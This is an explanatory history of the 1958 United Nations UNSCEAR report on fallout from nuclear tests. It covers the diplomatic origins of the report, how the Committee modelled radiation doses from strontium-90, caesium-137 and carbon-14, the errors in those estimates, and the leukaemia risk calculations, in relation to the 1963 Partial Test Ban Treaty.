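# The 1958 United Nations report on nuclear fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

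## Fallout, the call to stop testing and the committee of 1955

On 10 August 1958 the United Nations released the first comprehensive report of its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or the Committee). Scientists from fifteen countries had spent more than two years estimating how much radiation the world's population received from nuclear weapons tests and other sources, and what harm it might do. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

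According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), a United Nations booklet for general readers, the 1958 report gave governments the scientific basis for negotiating the treaty. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) credits the treaty more broadly to years of argument in which scientists, diplomats and citizens of many countries refused to accept that radioactivity from weapons tests was "permissible". The Committee had no mandate to make recommendations, including for a ban, and both sides in the dispute cited its findings.

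### What fallout is

Fallout is radioactive material that falls to the ground after a nuclear explosion. The explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into a mixture of lighter ones, most of them radioactive, and the heat vaporises them along with the bomb casing and often a good deal of soil. As the cloud cools, the vapour condenses into particles. The coarse ones drop within hours, close to the test site or downwind of it. The fine ones stay up, and how far they travel depends mostly on how high the cloud rises.

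Smaller explosions leave their debris in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain forms. Winds can carry this tropospheric fallout around the globe, but it comes down within weeks, mostly in the latitudes of the test. A hydrogen bomb with the force of a million tons of TNT (a megaton) or more lifts much of its debris into the stratosphere, above the weather. Stratospheric fallout takes months or years to come down and lands worldwide, though unevenly. According to Aoyama (2018), in *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*, stratospheric air in the Northern Hemisphere sinks mainly between 40 and 70 degrees north, and rain then washes out the particles. The heaviest deposits lie where sinking air and heavy rain coincide, in the seas around Japan and along the Gulf Stream.

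Measurements from Tokyo show how long the delay can be. No country tested in the atmosphere in 1959, yet in Aoyama's series 872 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre reached the ground there that year, about twice the 1958 figure (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The highest annual figure, 1,930, was for 1963, after the very large tests of 1961 and 1962. Stopping the tests could not end fallout at once, and fallout also reached countries, such as Japan, that had no nuclear weapons.

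Most of the radioactive atoms from an explosion decay before stratospheric debris returns to the ground. Iodine-131, which reaches people through fresh milk and collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of eight days, meaning that half of it decays in that time. It therefore matters mainly in fallout that comes down quickly. Three longer-lived substances mattered most for the world as a whole.

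Strontium-90, with a half-life of about 28 years, behaves chemically like calcium. Plants take it up from the soil, cows pass some of it into their milk, and the human body builds it into bone, where it irradiates the bone and the marrow that makes blood cells. People feared that it would cause bone cancer and leukaemia. The dose depends partly on diet. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), the Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin argued that people who lived on rice and wheat absorbed far more strontium than Europeans and North Americans, who got most of theirs from milk, because the cow had already filtered much of it out.

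Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and, like potassium, enters the body's soft tissues. Its penetrating gamma rays irradiate the whole body, including the reproductive organs, both from the ground and from within. This made it the main long-lived fission product of concern for hereditary damage.

Carbon-14 forms differently, when neutrons from the explosion strike nitrogen in the air. Cosmic rays also produce it naturally. It enters carbon dioxide, then plants, then every living body. Its yearly dose is small, but its half-life is more than 5,000 years, so it irradiates people for hundreds of generations. An estimate of total harm depends heavily on how many of those generations it includes.

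Scientists in 1958 expressed the dose to a person in rems or millirems (thousandths of a rem). One rem equals 10 millisieverts in today's units. Documents of the time also use the roentgen, which measures the ionisation that X-rays or gamma rays produce in air. For those rays, one roentgen is nearly equal to one rem. The curie measures the quantity of a radioactive substance by its rate of decay. For scale, British experts in 1956 put the dose from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays at about 0.1 roentgen a year, or roughly 100 millirem.

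### Castle Bravo and the standstill proposal

Fallout became a diplomatic matter after Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The yield of about 15 megatons was more than twice what the bomb's designers had expected. Fallout came down on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crewmen fell ill, and one died that September.

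A Japanese research ship, the *Shunkotsu-maru*, sampled the sea soon afterwards. Aoyama reports that the contamination stretched up to 2,000 kilometres west-northwest of the test site, with a maximum of more than 1,000 radioactive decays a minute in a litre of surface water. In the summer of 1955, a joint Canadian, Japanese and American expedition found only slight radioactivity across a large part of the western North Pacific.

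In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American bomb programme, said that Bravo's fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way" to people, animals or crops. Lindee and colleagues write that such reassurances prompted scientists, including some who had worked closely with the AEC, to challenge its authority. The AEC attributed the dissent to "emotionalism".

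On 2 April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, proposed a "standstill agreement" under which the nuclear powers would stop testing even if agreement on the weapons themselves had to wait. He was the first head of government to propose dealing with testing separately from disarmament, on which talks were deadlocked. The United States opposed the separation. In November 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles persuaded the French premier, Pierre Mendès-France, not to propose a test moratorium in a coming speech to the General Assembly. In February 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw nothing to gain from a separate ban on thermonuclear tests outside a proper disarmament agreement. But a month later Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's commissioners, asked him to give a worldwide moratorium further thought.

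In March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists, a group with roots in the wartime bomb project, suggested a United Nations commission on the dangers of test explosions. The commission would measure the contamination, evaluate opinion on the biological and genetic effects, establish an agreed danger threshold, and recommend to the General Assembly how to stay below it (FAS, 1955). The committee that the Assembly created nine months later took on the first two tasks but very little of the other two.

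### Resolution 913 (X)

The General Assembly took up the subject in the autumn of 1955 at the request of the United States and India. The United States wanted to discuss how to co-ordinate information on radiation and health. India wanted information on radiation, explicitly including the effects of thermonuclear test explosions, to circulate as widely as possible. American officials had already written in a memorandum that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health". The Indian delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, brought up the memorandum at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955).

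Menon attacked the reasoning behind such statements. Defenders of testing often pointed out that people had always lived with natural radiation. He replied that the danger lay in any increase over the level to which humans had adapted, and that even the smallest dose could cause mutations. Specialists had been moving toward the same view for some time. In 1946 the American body that set protection standards had begun to use the term "permissible" dose instead of "tolerance" dose, a change that Lindee and colleagues read as an implicit admission that nobody could certify a safe level. The effects of doses as low as those from fallout remained unconfirmed, and Brazil, for one, wanted more research before anyone drew conclusions.

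Eight countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed a scientific committee of eleven states. Much of the November debate was about its membership. The Latin American delegations complained that the proposal gave four seats to "Anglo-Saxon" countries and only one to Latin America, and they moved to add Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt. The United States and the United Kingdom argued that a larger committee would be unwieldy. The Latin Americans won, and the four countries joined the eleven already proposed: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, Sweden, Czechoslovakia, India, Japan and Brazil. A Soviet proposal to add Romania and the People's Republic of China failed.

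A less visible dispute had more bearing on what the Committee could eventually write. India wanted the Committee to evaluate collectively the reports it received. Sir Pierson Dixon of the United Kingdom objected that it was extraordinarily difficult to get even the geneticists of a single country to agree, and that the first task was to gather the facts. According to the UN General Assembly record, he would have let the Committee judge only how useful each report was. The Committee went well beyond this in the last chapter of its 1958 report, which combined physical and biological findings into numerical estimates of hazard. In the General Assembly debate that followed, the Indian delegate said these were the first such estimates in an international document.

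The Soviet Union also wanted the Assembly to take a position on the tests themselves. Dixon held that military questions had no place in the debate, and that mutations arising from peaceful uses of atomic energy deserved as much concern as those from fallout. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, replied that radiation from explosions was as different from the easily controlled radiation of peaceful uses as a hurricane is from a fan. The Western view prevailed. When the resolution came up for adoption on 3 December, at the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), Kuznetsov supported it, but listed as a serious weakness its failure to take a stand on the request of many countries for an end to testing.

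India made one last attempt to change the draft, which shut out mainland China by allowing the Committee to receive reports only from members of the United Nations or its specialised agencies. Menon called it absurd to study "man and his environment" with part of mankind left out, but he lost two votes, 28 to 21 and 30 to 22. The UN General Assembly then adopted resolution 913 (X), *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), without a vote.

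Under the resolution, the Committee was to collect reports from governments on levels of radiation and radioactivity in the environment, and on scientific work about the effects of radiation on people and their surroundings. It could recommend uniform methods for collecting samples and counting radioactivity, so that figures from different countries would be comparable. It had to report on its progress every year and, by July 1958, produce a summary of the reports it had received, with its evaluations and suggestions for further research.

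The Committee could not set exposure limits or run its own monitoring stations. The power to set limits remained with national authorities and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a voluntary body of specialists. The Philippines had suggested a United Nations monitoring service but did not press for it. The mandate did not provide for advice on weapons tests, and in 1958 the members argued over how far this omission restricted them.

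### Why Washington wanted a committee

AEC staff attributed the resolution to world concern over fallout, which the death of the Japanese fisherman had heightened. The United States had decided against offering a moratorium, but it could offer a study, and because its officials believed the tests were harmless, they had some reason to expect a reassuring result. The evidence for American motives comes from internal papers as well as speeches, and no single document explicitly describes the study as a substitute for a moratorium. That is a fairly safe inference from the order of events.

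American officials also cared what kind of body the committee would be. At the December session the US delegate, James Wadsworth, objected to the United Nations paying the members' travel costs, arguing that the scientists represented governments and should not appear to serve in a personal capacity. The biophysicist Gioacchino Failla, an AEC adviser, worried that the committee might become a political agency and undermine the International Commission on Radiological Protection. By the first meeting, in March 1956, American officials wanted to avoid attention. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Briefing Note re Status Report Item 24.b* (1956), a White House staff paper, forecast "the usual political maneuvering from unfriendly sources" about China and the dangers of testing. The sessions would be closed to the public, and the American mission was keeping them "low key", without press releases.

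Other governments had their own reasons for wanting an international study. Sweden had been among the first to suggest one. Australia saw no cause for alarm so far but was unwilling to accept that conclusion without discussion. Its delegate told the UN General Assembly that it might take a hundred years to assess the genetic effects, so measurements should begin immediately, if only to give later generations a baseline. India believed that countries without a stake in the weapons would make the best judges.

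The reliance on national reports favoured countries with large research programmes. In 1958 the United States delegate told the UN General Assembly that about a fifth of the Committee's reports and papers were American, and that the United States had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries. India complained in the same debate that the main data came from a few countries and were grossly inadequate for calculating world averages.

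### The national reports of 1956

Two national studies appeared in June 1956, early enough for the Committee to use them: *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, by the US National Academy of Sciences, and *The Hazards to Man of Nuclear and Allied Radiations*, by the United Kingdom's Medical Research Council. Both were relevant to a test ban, and within weeks the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) sent an analysis of them to Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, at his request.

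The British report compared fallout with natural radiation, which made the numbers look small. It started from the dose that a person always outdoors would receive from all the weapons exploded so far, about 0.035 roentgen. It divided this by three because weather carries radioactive material away, and by seven because people in Britain spend most of their lives in and around buildings. The result was between 0.001 and 0.002 roentgen over fifty years, a few hundredths of one per cent of the natural dose. If testing went on indefinitely at the recent rate, fallout would level off in about a hundred years and give the average person 0.026 roentgen over thirty years, or 0.9 per cent of the natural dose. The report's estimate for strontium-90 was at most 0.045 curie per square mile by 1965, compared with about one curie of natural radium in the top foot of soil.

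These figures are averages for one country, and they compare fallout with natural radiation, the comparison Menon had objected to. If there is no dose below which radiation is harmless, even a tiny addition to each person's dose can cause a considerable number of illnesses across the world's population.

The two reports were also less independent than they looked. The Academy's study had private funding from the Rockefeller Foundation and a reputation for detachment. Archival research has since shown that the Academy's scientists, the AEC and the British Medical Research Council carefully negotiated its text, and that the consensus behind it was fragile. The agreement between the American and British findings is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if the two groups had worked separately. In 1958 the US delegate noted with satisfaction that the Committee's table of doses corresponded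 very closely to the Academy's.

### Main events, 1954 to 1963

- **1 March 1954:** The United States explodes Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll.
- **2 April 1954:** Nehru proposes a standstill agreement on tests.
- **3 December 1955:** The General Assembly creates the Committee by resolution 913 (X).
- **March 1956:** The Committee meets for the first time.
- **June 1956:** The US National Academy of Sciences and the UK Medical Research Council publish their reports.
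- **14 November 1957:** The General Assembly asks the Committee to finish its report as early as possible.
- **13 June 1958:** The Committee sends its report to the Secretary-General, by the United Nations chronology of that year.
- **July to August 1958:** Eastern and Western specialists meet in Geneva, at the Conference of Experts, to discuss whether they could detect violations of a test ban.
- **10 August 1958:** The United Nations releases the 1958 report.
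- **31 October 1958:** Test-ban negotiations open in Geneva. The three nuclear powers stop testing within days.
- **September 1961:** The Soviet Union resumes atmospheric tests.
- **1962:** Atmospheric tests reach their highest yearly total, 118 explosions with a combined yield of about 170 megatons.
- **5 August 1963:** The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow.

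## How the report estimated radiation doses from fallout

In 1956, British scientists had estimated the dose to people in one country. The Committee had to estimate doses for the world's population, and it had to include future years because much of the debris from past tests had yet to come down. Its specialists calculated the future doses with a simple model of how strontium-90 and caesium-137 move from the stratosphere to the ground, into food and into the body.

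The report's chapter on radiation levels, UNSCEAR's *Physical data* (1958), is nine pages long and leaves the details of the fallout model to Annex D. The fullest account of the method is the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper by the UN secretariat and a group of the Committee's experts. They finished it just before the Committee's June 1958 session, so the members had no time to study and accept it, but thought it useful enough to make available. It uses Annex D's assumptions about fallout and diet, and its lifetime doses are close to those in the annex. The main difference is that Annex D adds up the doses to the generation that would receive the most radiation, while the working paper adds up all the doses that would ever follow from the tests.

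### The measurements

UNSCEAR's 22-page *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) catalogues what governments sent in. For fallout on the ground and in food, the working group drew on British, Japanese, Mexican, Dutch, Canadian and American studies, among others.

The basic technique was to leave a container in the open and analyse whatever fell into it for strontium-90. The container was a high-walled stainless-steel pot in New York City and a galvanised tub in Pittsburgh. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958) has tables of such results, along with concentrations in air and water and amounts in food and human bone. In Britain and the United States, physicists also measured caesium-137 directly in living people, whose bodies give off its gamma rays.

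From these data the specialists took two starting values for the end of 1958, both averaged over the whole surface of the Earth. Strontium-90 was coming down at 1.5 millicuries per square kilometre a year, and 5 millicuries per square kilometre already lay on the ground. (One millicurie per square kilometre is 37 becquerels per square metre.)

### From the stratosphere to the ground

The model treats the stratosphere as a single tank with a slow leak. Three equations describe it:

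- F = kQ
- dQ/dt = n − λQ − F
- dS/dt = F − λS

Q is the amount of strontium-90 in the stratosphere, F is the amount that falls in a year, S is the amount deposited on the ground, and n is the amount that new tests add to the stratosphere in a year, all per square kilometre of the Earth's surface. The first equation makes yearly fallout a fixed fraction, k, of the amount in the stratosphere. The second shows the stratospheric amount growing with new tests and shrinking through radioactive decay and fallout. The third shows the deposit on the ground growing with fallout and shrinking through decay.

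Physicists knew that the decay constant λ for strontium-90 was about 0.025 per year, which corresponds to a half-life of about 28 years, but they did not know k, the rate at which particles fell out of the air. The working group took k to be 0.1 per year, which means a particle would stay up for ten years on average. Other estimates from the period ranged from 0.07 to 0.2 per year, or averages of roughly fourteen to five years. The group used the same equations for caesium-137, because its half-life is similar, and assumed equal deposits of the two substances.

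The specialists' estimate of how much debris was still in the stratosphere also depended on k, whose value was a guess. If the 1.5 millicuries that came down each year were a tenth of the stock, the stock would be 15 millicuries, and three quarters of the long-lived debris would still be to fall.

An average over the Earth's surface is a poor measure of people's exposure, since most of the surface is ocean and fallout was heaviest in the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where a large share of humanity lives. Weighting each latitude by its population roughly doubled the average, giving starting values for the world's population of 3 millicuries per square kilometre a year for fallout and 10 millicuries per square kilometre for the deposit. The group kept the factor of two for all later years, although they thought it might approach one after the tests ended.

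Local fallout could differ greatly from even the weighted average. According to Japanese measurements that Aoyama compiled, 422 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, or about 11 millicuries per square kilometre, fell on Tokyo in 1958. This is nearly four times the average that the model used for the world's population.

### Two assumptions about future tests

The dose also depended on future nuclear testing. The working group wrote that this could not be predicted scientifically, and calculated doses for two cases.

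Under assumption (a), tests continue at a rate that keeps fallout at its 1958 level. This requires adding 1.875 millicuries per square kilometre to the stratosphere each year to replace what falls and what decays. Under assumption (b), tests continue at the average rate of 1954 to 1958, which the group calculated as 4.25 millicuries per square kilometre a year. This is more than double the first rate because, according to the model, the tests of those five years had put debris into the stratosphere much faster than it came down. At that pace, the amount of debris in the stratosphere would keep growing, and fallout on the world's population would rise from 3 to 6.8 millicuries per square kilometre a year.

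### From the ground to the dose

The dose to the reproductive organs came mainly from caesium-137, and the working group calculated its external and internal parts separately.

To estimate the external dose, the group started with a deposit of one millicurie per square kilometre on a perfectly flat surface, whose direct rays would give 0.08 millirem a year in the open. The body's own tissue reduces this dose to six tenths of its value, and scattered radiation doubles it. The group then divided by ten because rain washes caesium into the soil and people spend much of their time indoors. This gave about 0.01 millirem a year for each millicurie per square kilometre.

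The report estimated the internal dose from measurements of people. In 1956 and 1957, caesium in the body gave the average Briton or American about 1 millirem a year, when about 3 millicuries per square kilometre fell on the two countries annually. Plants take up little caesium from soil, and the body excretes it fairly quickly, so the report calculated this dose from the current rate of fallout rather than the accumulated deposit. The dose was about 0.3 millirem for each millicurie per square kilometre that fell in a year.

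These constants are enough to work out the dose under assumption (a). Fallout stays at 3. The deposit grows until as much decays each year as falls, which happens when 0.025 × S = 3, so S = 120. (The approach is slow: after a century the deposit would have reached a little over nine tenths of this level.) The yearly dose at that point is:

0.3 × 3 + 0.01 × 120 = 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 millirem.

Under assumption (b), fallout levels off at 6.8 and the deposit at 272. The same calculation gives a dose of 2.04 + 2.72, or about 4.8 millirem a year.

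### Dose commitment

The figure of 2.1 millirem is also the total dose that a single year of tests would deliver over all future years, which the specialists called the dose commitment. The United Nations working paper relied on this second meaning.

The two numbers are equal because both are sums of the same yearly doses. One year of tests gives people a little radiation each year for generations. If tests continue at a constant rate for long enough, people in any given year receive the first-year dose from the latest tests, the second-year dose from the previous year's tests, and so on back to the beginning. These doses add up to the total that a single year of tests delivers over all the years that follow.

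The totals in the working paper confirm this. If tests stopped at the end of 1958, stratospheric fallout would give the reproductive organs 24 millirem over all time. If they stopped in 1968 instead, the total under assumption (a) would be 45 millirem. Ten more years of tests would add 21 millirem, or 2.1 millirem for each year of testing.

By the end of 1958, people had received only 3.2 of the 24 millirem expected from tests up to that year. Even accurate measurements of the current dose would therefore have missed most of the exposure that those tests would cause. This total makes sense as a measure of harm only if harm is proportional to dose, so that a millirem counts the same whenever a person receives it. If radiation does no damage below some threshold, harm depends on how much each individual accumulates. For that case, the group calculated the highest dose that anyone would receive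 over a lifetime.

Tropospheric fallout needed a separate and much cruder estimate, because nobody knew its distribution well enough to average it over the world's population and there were few data on short-lived substances in food. The group reasoned that a large internal dose from these substances would have shown up in gamma-ray measurements of people, and settled on 0.5 millirem for each year of tests. This brought the totals to 2.6 and 5.3 millirem.

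Some people would receive much more than the average dose. Strontium-89, which has a half-life of 51 days, reached children through fresh milk. Infants whose bones began to harden as the seasonal peak arrived could receive about 10 millirem to the bone marrow in their first year, compared with about 0.1 millirem a year for the population as a whole.

### Milk, rice and bone marrow

Strontium-90 gives most of its dose to bone and marrow and stays in the skeleton for decades, so the calculation is longer than for caesium. The working paper divides it into sixteen steps, from the rate at which tests inject strontium into the stratosphere to the average dose per person. Many of these steps require a separate assumption.

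What counts is the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in the diet, because the body uses both to build bone. Scientists had measured the ratio in milk from Britain and from Perry in New York State, and in rice from Japan. The working group then imagined two populations, one that got all its calcium from milk and one that got it all from rice. For each millicurie of strontium-90 per square kilometre of ground, new bone would contain 0.15 picocuries per gram of calcium in the milk drinkers and 0.9 in the rice eaters. (A picocurie is a millionth of a millionth of a curie.)

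The rest of the calculation is the same for both groups. One picocurie of strontium per gram of calcium gives the marrow an average of 0.6 millirem a year. A factor of 0.5 allows for how people of different ages take up and retain strontium. With a deposit of 120, the dose commitment from one year of tests under assumption (a) is 0.15 × 120 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 5.4 millirem for the milk drinkers and 32 millirem for the rice eaters. Under assumption (b), the doses are 12 and 73 millirem.

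The sixfold difference thus comes entirely from diet, because rice eaters don't benefit from the filtering by cows that Zorin later described in the General Assembly. No country lives on a single food, so the two figures illustrate dietary extremes and don't estimate the dose for any actual population. But they showed that people in parts of Asia might receive several times the marrow dose of Europeans from the same fallout deposit, which a world average would have concealed.

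Data on how fast the skeleton replaces its minerals were poor, so the group tried the two extremes, instant replacement and none at all. The age factor changed only from about 0.5 to 0.8, which made the biology of bone one of the smaller problems in the estimate. If bone renews itself quickly, children lose more of the strontium they have taken up, but adults absorb more, and the two effects largely cancel.

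### Carbon-14

The carbon-14 estimate covered a far longer period. Measurements in New Zealand and in northern countries showed that the tests had raised the carbon-14 in the air near the ground by 5 to 10 per cent since 1954. The working group assumed that this was only a quarter of the carbon-14 the explosions had produced and that the rest was still in the stratosphere, as it had inferred for strontium. In time, all of it would mix with the carbon in living things and the oceans, a pool about 60 times as large as the carbon in the atmosphere. The lasting increase in carbon-14 would be between a third and two thirds of one per cent.

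Natural carbon-14 gives the reproductive organs about 1.5 millirem a year, so the increase would add only 0.005 to 0.01 millirem a year. But carbon-14 decays so slowly that the total dose would equal 8,000 years at that rate, or 40 to 80 millirem. This is more than the 27 millirem the group calculated for all the other fallout from tests up to 1958.

The group listed the carbon-14 dose separately. They did not know how to weigh a dose to people living thousands of years later against the same dose received within a lifetime, so they left carbon-14 out of their estimates of illness. This is defensible, but their main totals therefore omit what may have been the largest part of the dose commitment.

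### Comparison with natural and medical radiation

The working paper's calculations for natural radiation imply a dose of about 100 millirem a year, the same as the British figure from 1956. The table compares this dose with the doses from one year of tests.

| Dose in millirem | Assumption (a) | Assumption (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive organs, without carbon-14 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Bone marrow, milk diet | 5.4 | 12 |
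| Bone marrow, rice diet | 32 | 73 |
| One year of natural radiation | about 100 | about 100 |

The estimated fallout dose to the reproductive organs was small compared with the natural dose. If tests stopped in 1958, the most exposed people would receive 18 millirem over thirty years, about 0.6 per cent of the natural dose. If tests continued indefinitely, they would receive 78 or 158 millirem, which is 2.6 or 5.3 per cent of the natural dose. This is three to six times the British estimate for indefinite testing, partly because the British had divided the outdoor dose by 21 to allow for weather and buildings, while the working group divided it by ten.

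Under assumption (b), the bone marrow of people on a rice diet would eventually receive up to 6,760 millirem from fallout over a seventy-year life, nearly as much as from natural sources. Readers could therefore conclude from the same calculation either that fallout added a few per cent to natural radiation or that it could almost double the dose to the marrow, depending on which organ, diet and future course of testing they considered.

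Medical radiation was usually a larger source of exposure than fallout in countries with modern medicine. Estimates of the average medical dose ranged from 10 millirem a year in Norway to 58 in France, most of it from diagnostic X-rays. In the 1958 report, the Committee cautioned against a simple comparison. According to a news report of the day, the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, it pointed out that medical exposure affects only a fraction of the population, while fallout reaches everyone to some extent. Governments could influence the use of X-rays and future tests, but could do nothing about natural radiation or the debris already in the stratosphere.

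### What was weak in the estimates

The Committee called its estimates tentative, with "wide margins of uncertainty". Some of the uncertainty came from thin data, such as a diet model that relied on milk from two countries and rice from one, and some came from constants that the specialists had to choose from a wide range. Published values of the factor for the effect of weather and buildings ran from 3 to 21, and the group warned that the true uncertainty might be greater. Using 3 instead of 10 raises the dose under assumption (a) from 2.1 to 4.7 millirem, while using 21 lowers it to about 1.4.

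The ten-year residence time proved to be the most serious error. The moratorium that began in November 1958 was an unplanned test of it. With k = 0.1, fallout should have declined by about 12 per cent a year once the injections stopped. According to Aoyama, the yearly deposit of caesium-137 in Tokyo fell by almost three quarters between 1959 and 1960. By 1967 it had fallen 96 per cent from its 1963 peak, compared with the 39 per cent the model would have predicted. These figures suggest a k of about 0.8, or a residence time of little more than a year. Tokyo is only one station, and the residence time varies with the height and latitude of the explosion, but this variation could not plausibly account for a difference of almost nine years.

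Direct sampling also showed that the single-tank model was too simple. From the autumn of 1957, American U-2 aircraft collected air at up to 70,000 feet. The Defense Atomic Support Agency (1960), which ran the programme for the Pentagon, found that the debris was unevenly distributed. The Committee later adopted a model with separate polar and equatorial regions, each with several layers. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to UNSCEAR's 2000 report, describes this model.

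A shorter residence time has two opposite effects on the doses. One is to raise them, because less strontium decays before it lands. The share that reaches the ground is k/(k + λ), which is 80 per cent when k is 0.1 and about 98 per cent when k is 1. UNSCEAR later put the loss on the way down at 2 to 3 per cent, which agrees with the higher value of k. The 1958 model therefore understated the eventual deposit from a given amount of debris in the stratosphere by nearly a fifth.

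But the estimate of the amount of debris also depended on k. If the yearly fallout of 1.5 millicuries was nearly the whole stock rather than a tenth of it, far less debris remained in the stratosphere. Repeating the calculation with k = 1 and the same ground measurements gives a stock of 1.5 millicuries instead of 15. The dose from tests up to 1958 drops from 24 millirem to about 9, and the dose commitment under assumption (b) drops from 4.8 to about 1.9. Only assumption (a), which fixes the fallout rate directly, still gives 2.1. The carbon-14 estimate would also fall, to between 13 and 26 millirem, because it relied on the same division between stratosphere and ground.

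The working group had written that its assumption about the stratosphere would not critically affect the total dose to the reproductive organs. That is true if one knows how much debris the tests injected there, but the group had inferred the amount from k.

A rough check suggests that the actual deposit was between the two calculations. The UNSCEAR annex puts the worldwide deposit of strontium-90 from all atmospheric tests at 604 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels), or about 32 millicuries per square kilometre of the Earth's surface. Tests up to 1958 made up about a third of the total explosive yield, so their share would be about 11 millicuries per square kilometre. The 1958 model gives 17 (the 5 already on the ground plus 80 per cent of the 15 in the stratosphere), and the version with k = 1 gives about 6.5. Estimating the share from yield is imprecise, because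 only fission produces strontium-90 and some of the debris fell near the test sites. Even so, the working group probably overestimated the long-lived fallout from past tests by roughly 50 per cent.

Future testing was at least as uncertain as the behavior of the stratosphere, and neither of the report's assumptions about testing came true. The nuclear powers stopped testing for nearly three years, then exploded about 257 megatons in the atmosphere in 1961 and 1962, compared with roughly 140 in the five years on which assumption (b) was based.

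### Later estimates of the total dose

Several countries measured how much strontium-90 was deposited each year while the tests continued. As these measurements accumulated, the Committee could use them to calculate doses, without assuming how much strontium-90 the explosions had produced or how long it stayed in the atmosphere. The results are still estimates, particularly for the short-lived substances, on which there are fewer data.

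The Committee estimated the total dose from all atmospheric tests, conducted from 1945 to 1980, at 30 million person-sieverts, according to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). This total is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, including people not yet born. About 93 per cent of it comes from substances that people inhale or swallow. In 2000, the Committee stated that its earlier assessments of the total were "complete and still valid".

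For comparison, *UNSCEAR 2000 sources of ionizing radiation* puts the average person's dose from natural sources at 2.4 millisieverts (240 millirem) a year. This is higher than the 1958 figure mainly because it includes the dose to the lungs from radon. At that rate, three billion people, about the world's population in 1960, would receive 30 million person-sieverts in a little over four years. But the dose from fallout, which includes carbon-14, is spread over a much longer time, and IARC suggests that it might be more appropriate to stop counting once the yearly dose becomes insignificant. In the United Kingdom, the dose from fallout had declined to about 0.2 per cent of the average background dose by 2000.

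## How the report turned doses into estimates of illness

To turn a dose in millirem into a number of sick people, the Committee needed to know how much disease a given dose causes. One chapter of the 1958 report, UNSCEAR's *Somatic effects of radiation* (1958), covers harm to exposed people, and another, UNSCEAR's *Genetic effects of radiation* (1958), covers harm to their descendants. The working paper on fallout doses then calculated totals for leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, in exposed people and for serious inherited defects in their descendants.

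Bone cancer was also a concern because strontium-90 lodges in bone, but there was little human evidence. *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), a Federation of American Scientists pamphlet that tried to reconcile the opposing views on fallout, reviewed 44 adults who had taken radium as a medicine decades earlier. The dose was reliably known for only one of those who developed bone cancer. It was about 1,000 times the natural dose, and three other patients had received three or four times as much without developing cancer. The working paper has no total for bone cancer.

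### Leukaemia in bomb survivors and X-ray patients

The evidence on leukaemia was better. It came mainly from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and from British patients treated with X-rays for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the number of cases in both groups was roughly proportional to the dose. Leukaemia was also more common among radiologists and among patients who had received X-rays for an enlarged thymus gland.

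The working group estimated from these data that a dose of 1 rem to the whole bone marrow would cause 1.5 extra cases a year in every million people for 15 years. The total was 22.5 cases per million, which they rounded to 23. They stopped at 15 years because the yearly rate seemed to decline about ten years after exposure. If the risk lasted for life, the total would be 52 cases per million, or 2.3 times as high.

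Other scientists using much the same evidence made higher estimates. The Federation, which relied partly on work by the geneticist Edward Lewis, thought that natural radiation might cause 10 to 20 per cent of all leukaemia. The United Nations working group's constant implies that natural radiation causes 6,800 cases a year among three billion people. That would be about 3 per cent of all cases if the Federation's figure of 7 cases per 100,000 people a year applied everywhere.

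### With and without a threshold

Most of the evidence came from people who had received large doses in a short time, but fallout gave people only a few millirem a year, too little for anyone to observe the effect directly. If the marrow can repair slight damage, there may be a threshold, a dose below which radiation causes no leukaemia. If a single damaged cell can start the disease, every dose carries some risk, and the simplest assumption, called the linear no-threshold assumption, is that half the dose causes half the cases.

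The working group calculated its leukaemia estimates both ways. It said it chose the two assumptions because they gave extreme results, and that it did not consider them more likely than others. In both cases it assumed that a dose received slowly does as much harm as the same dose received quickly, and so made no allowance for recovery.

If radiation causes illness only above a threshold dose, the number of cases depends on whether anyone's lifetime dose from all sources exceeds that threshold. The group wrote that the available data allowed a threshold anywhere between 0 and 400 rem.

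In the worst case the group considered, the marrow of rice eaters would receive an average of 6.8 rem from fallout over a lifetime. Strontium is unevenly distributed in bone, so the most exposed marrow cells might receive ten times the average, or nearly 70 rem. If the threshold for leukaemia were 400 rem, fallout would cause no cases even then, except perhaps where local deposits were very heavy. If the threshold were 20 rem, some people's doses would exceed it. The group therefore did not estimate the number of cases under the threshold assumption, and noted only that it would be much smaller than the number of people above the threshold and could be zero.

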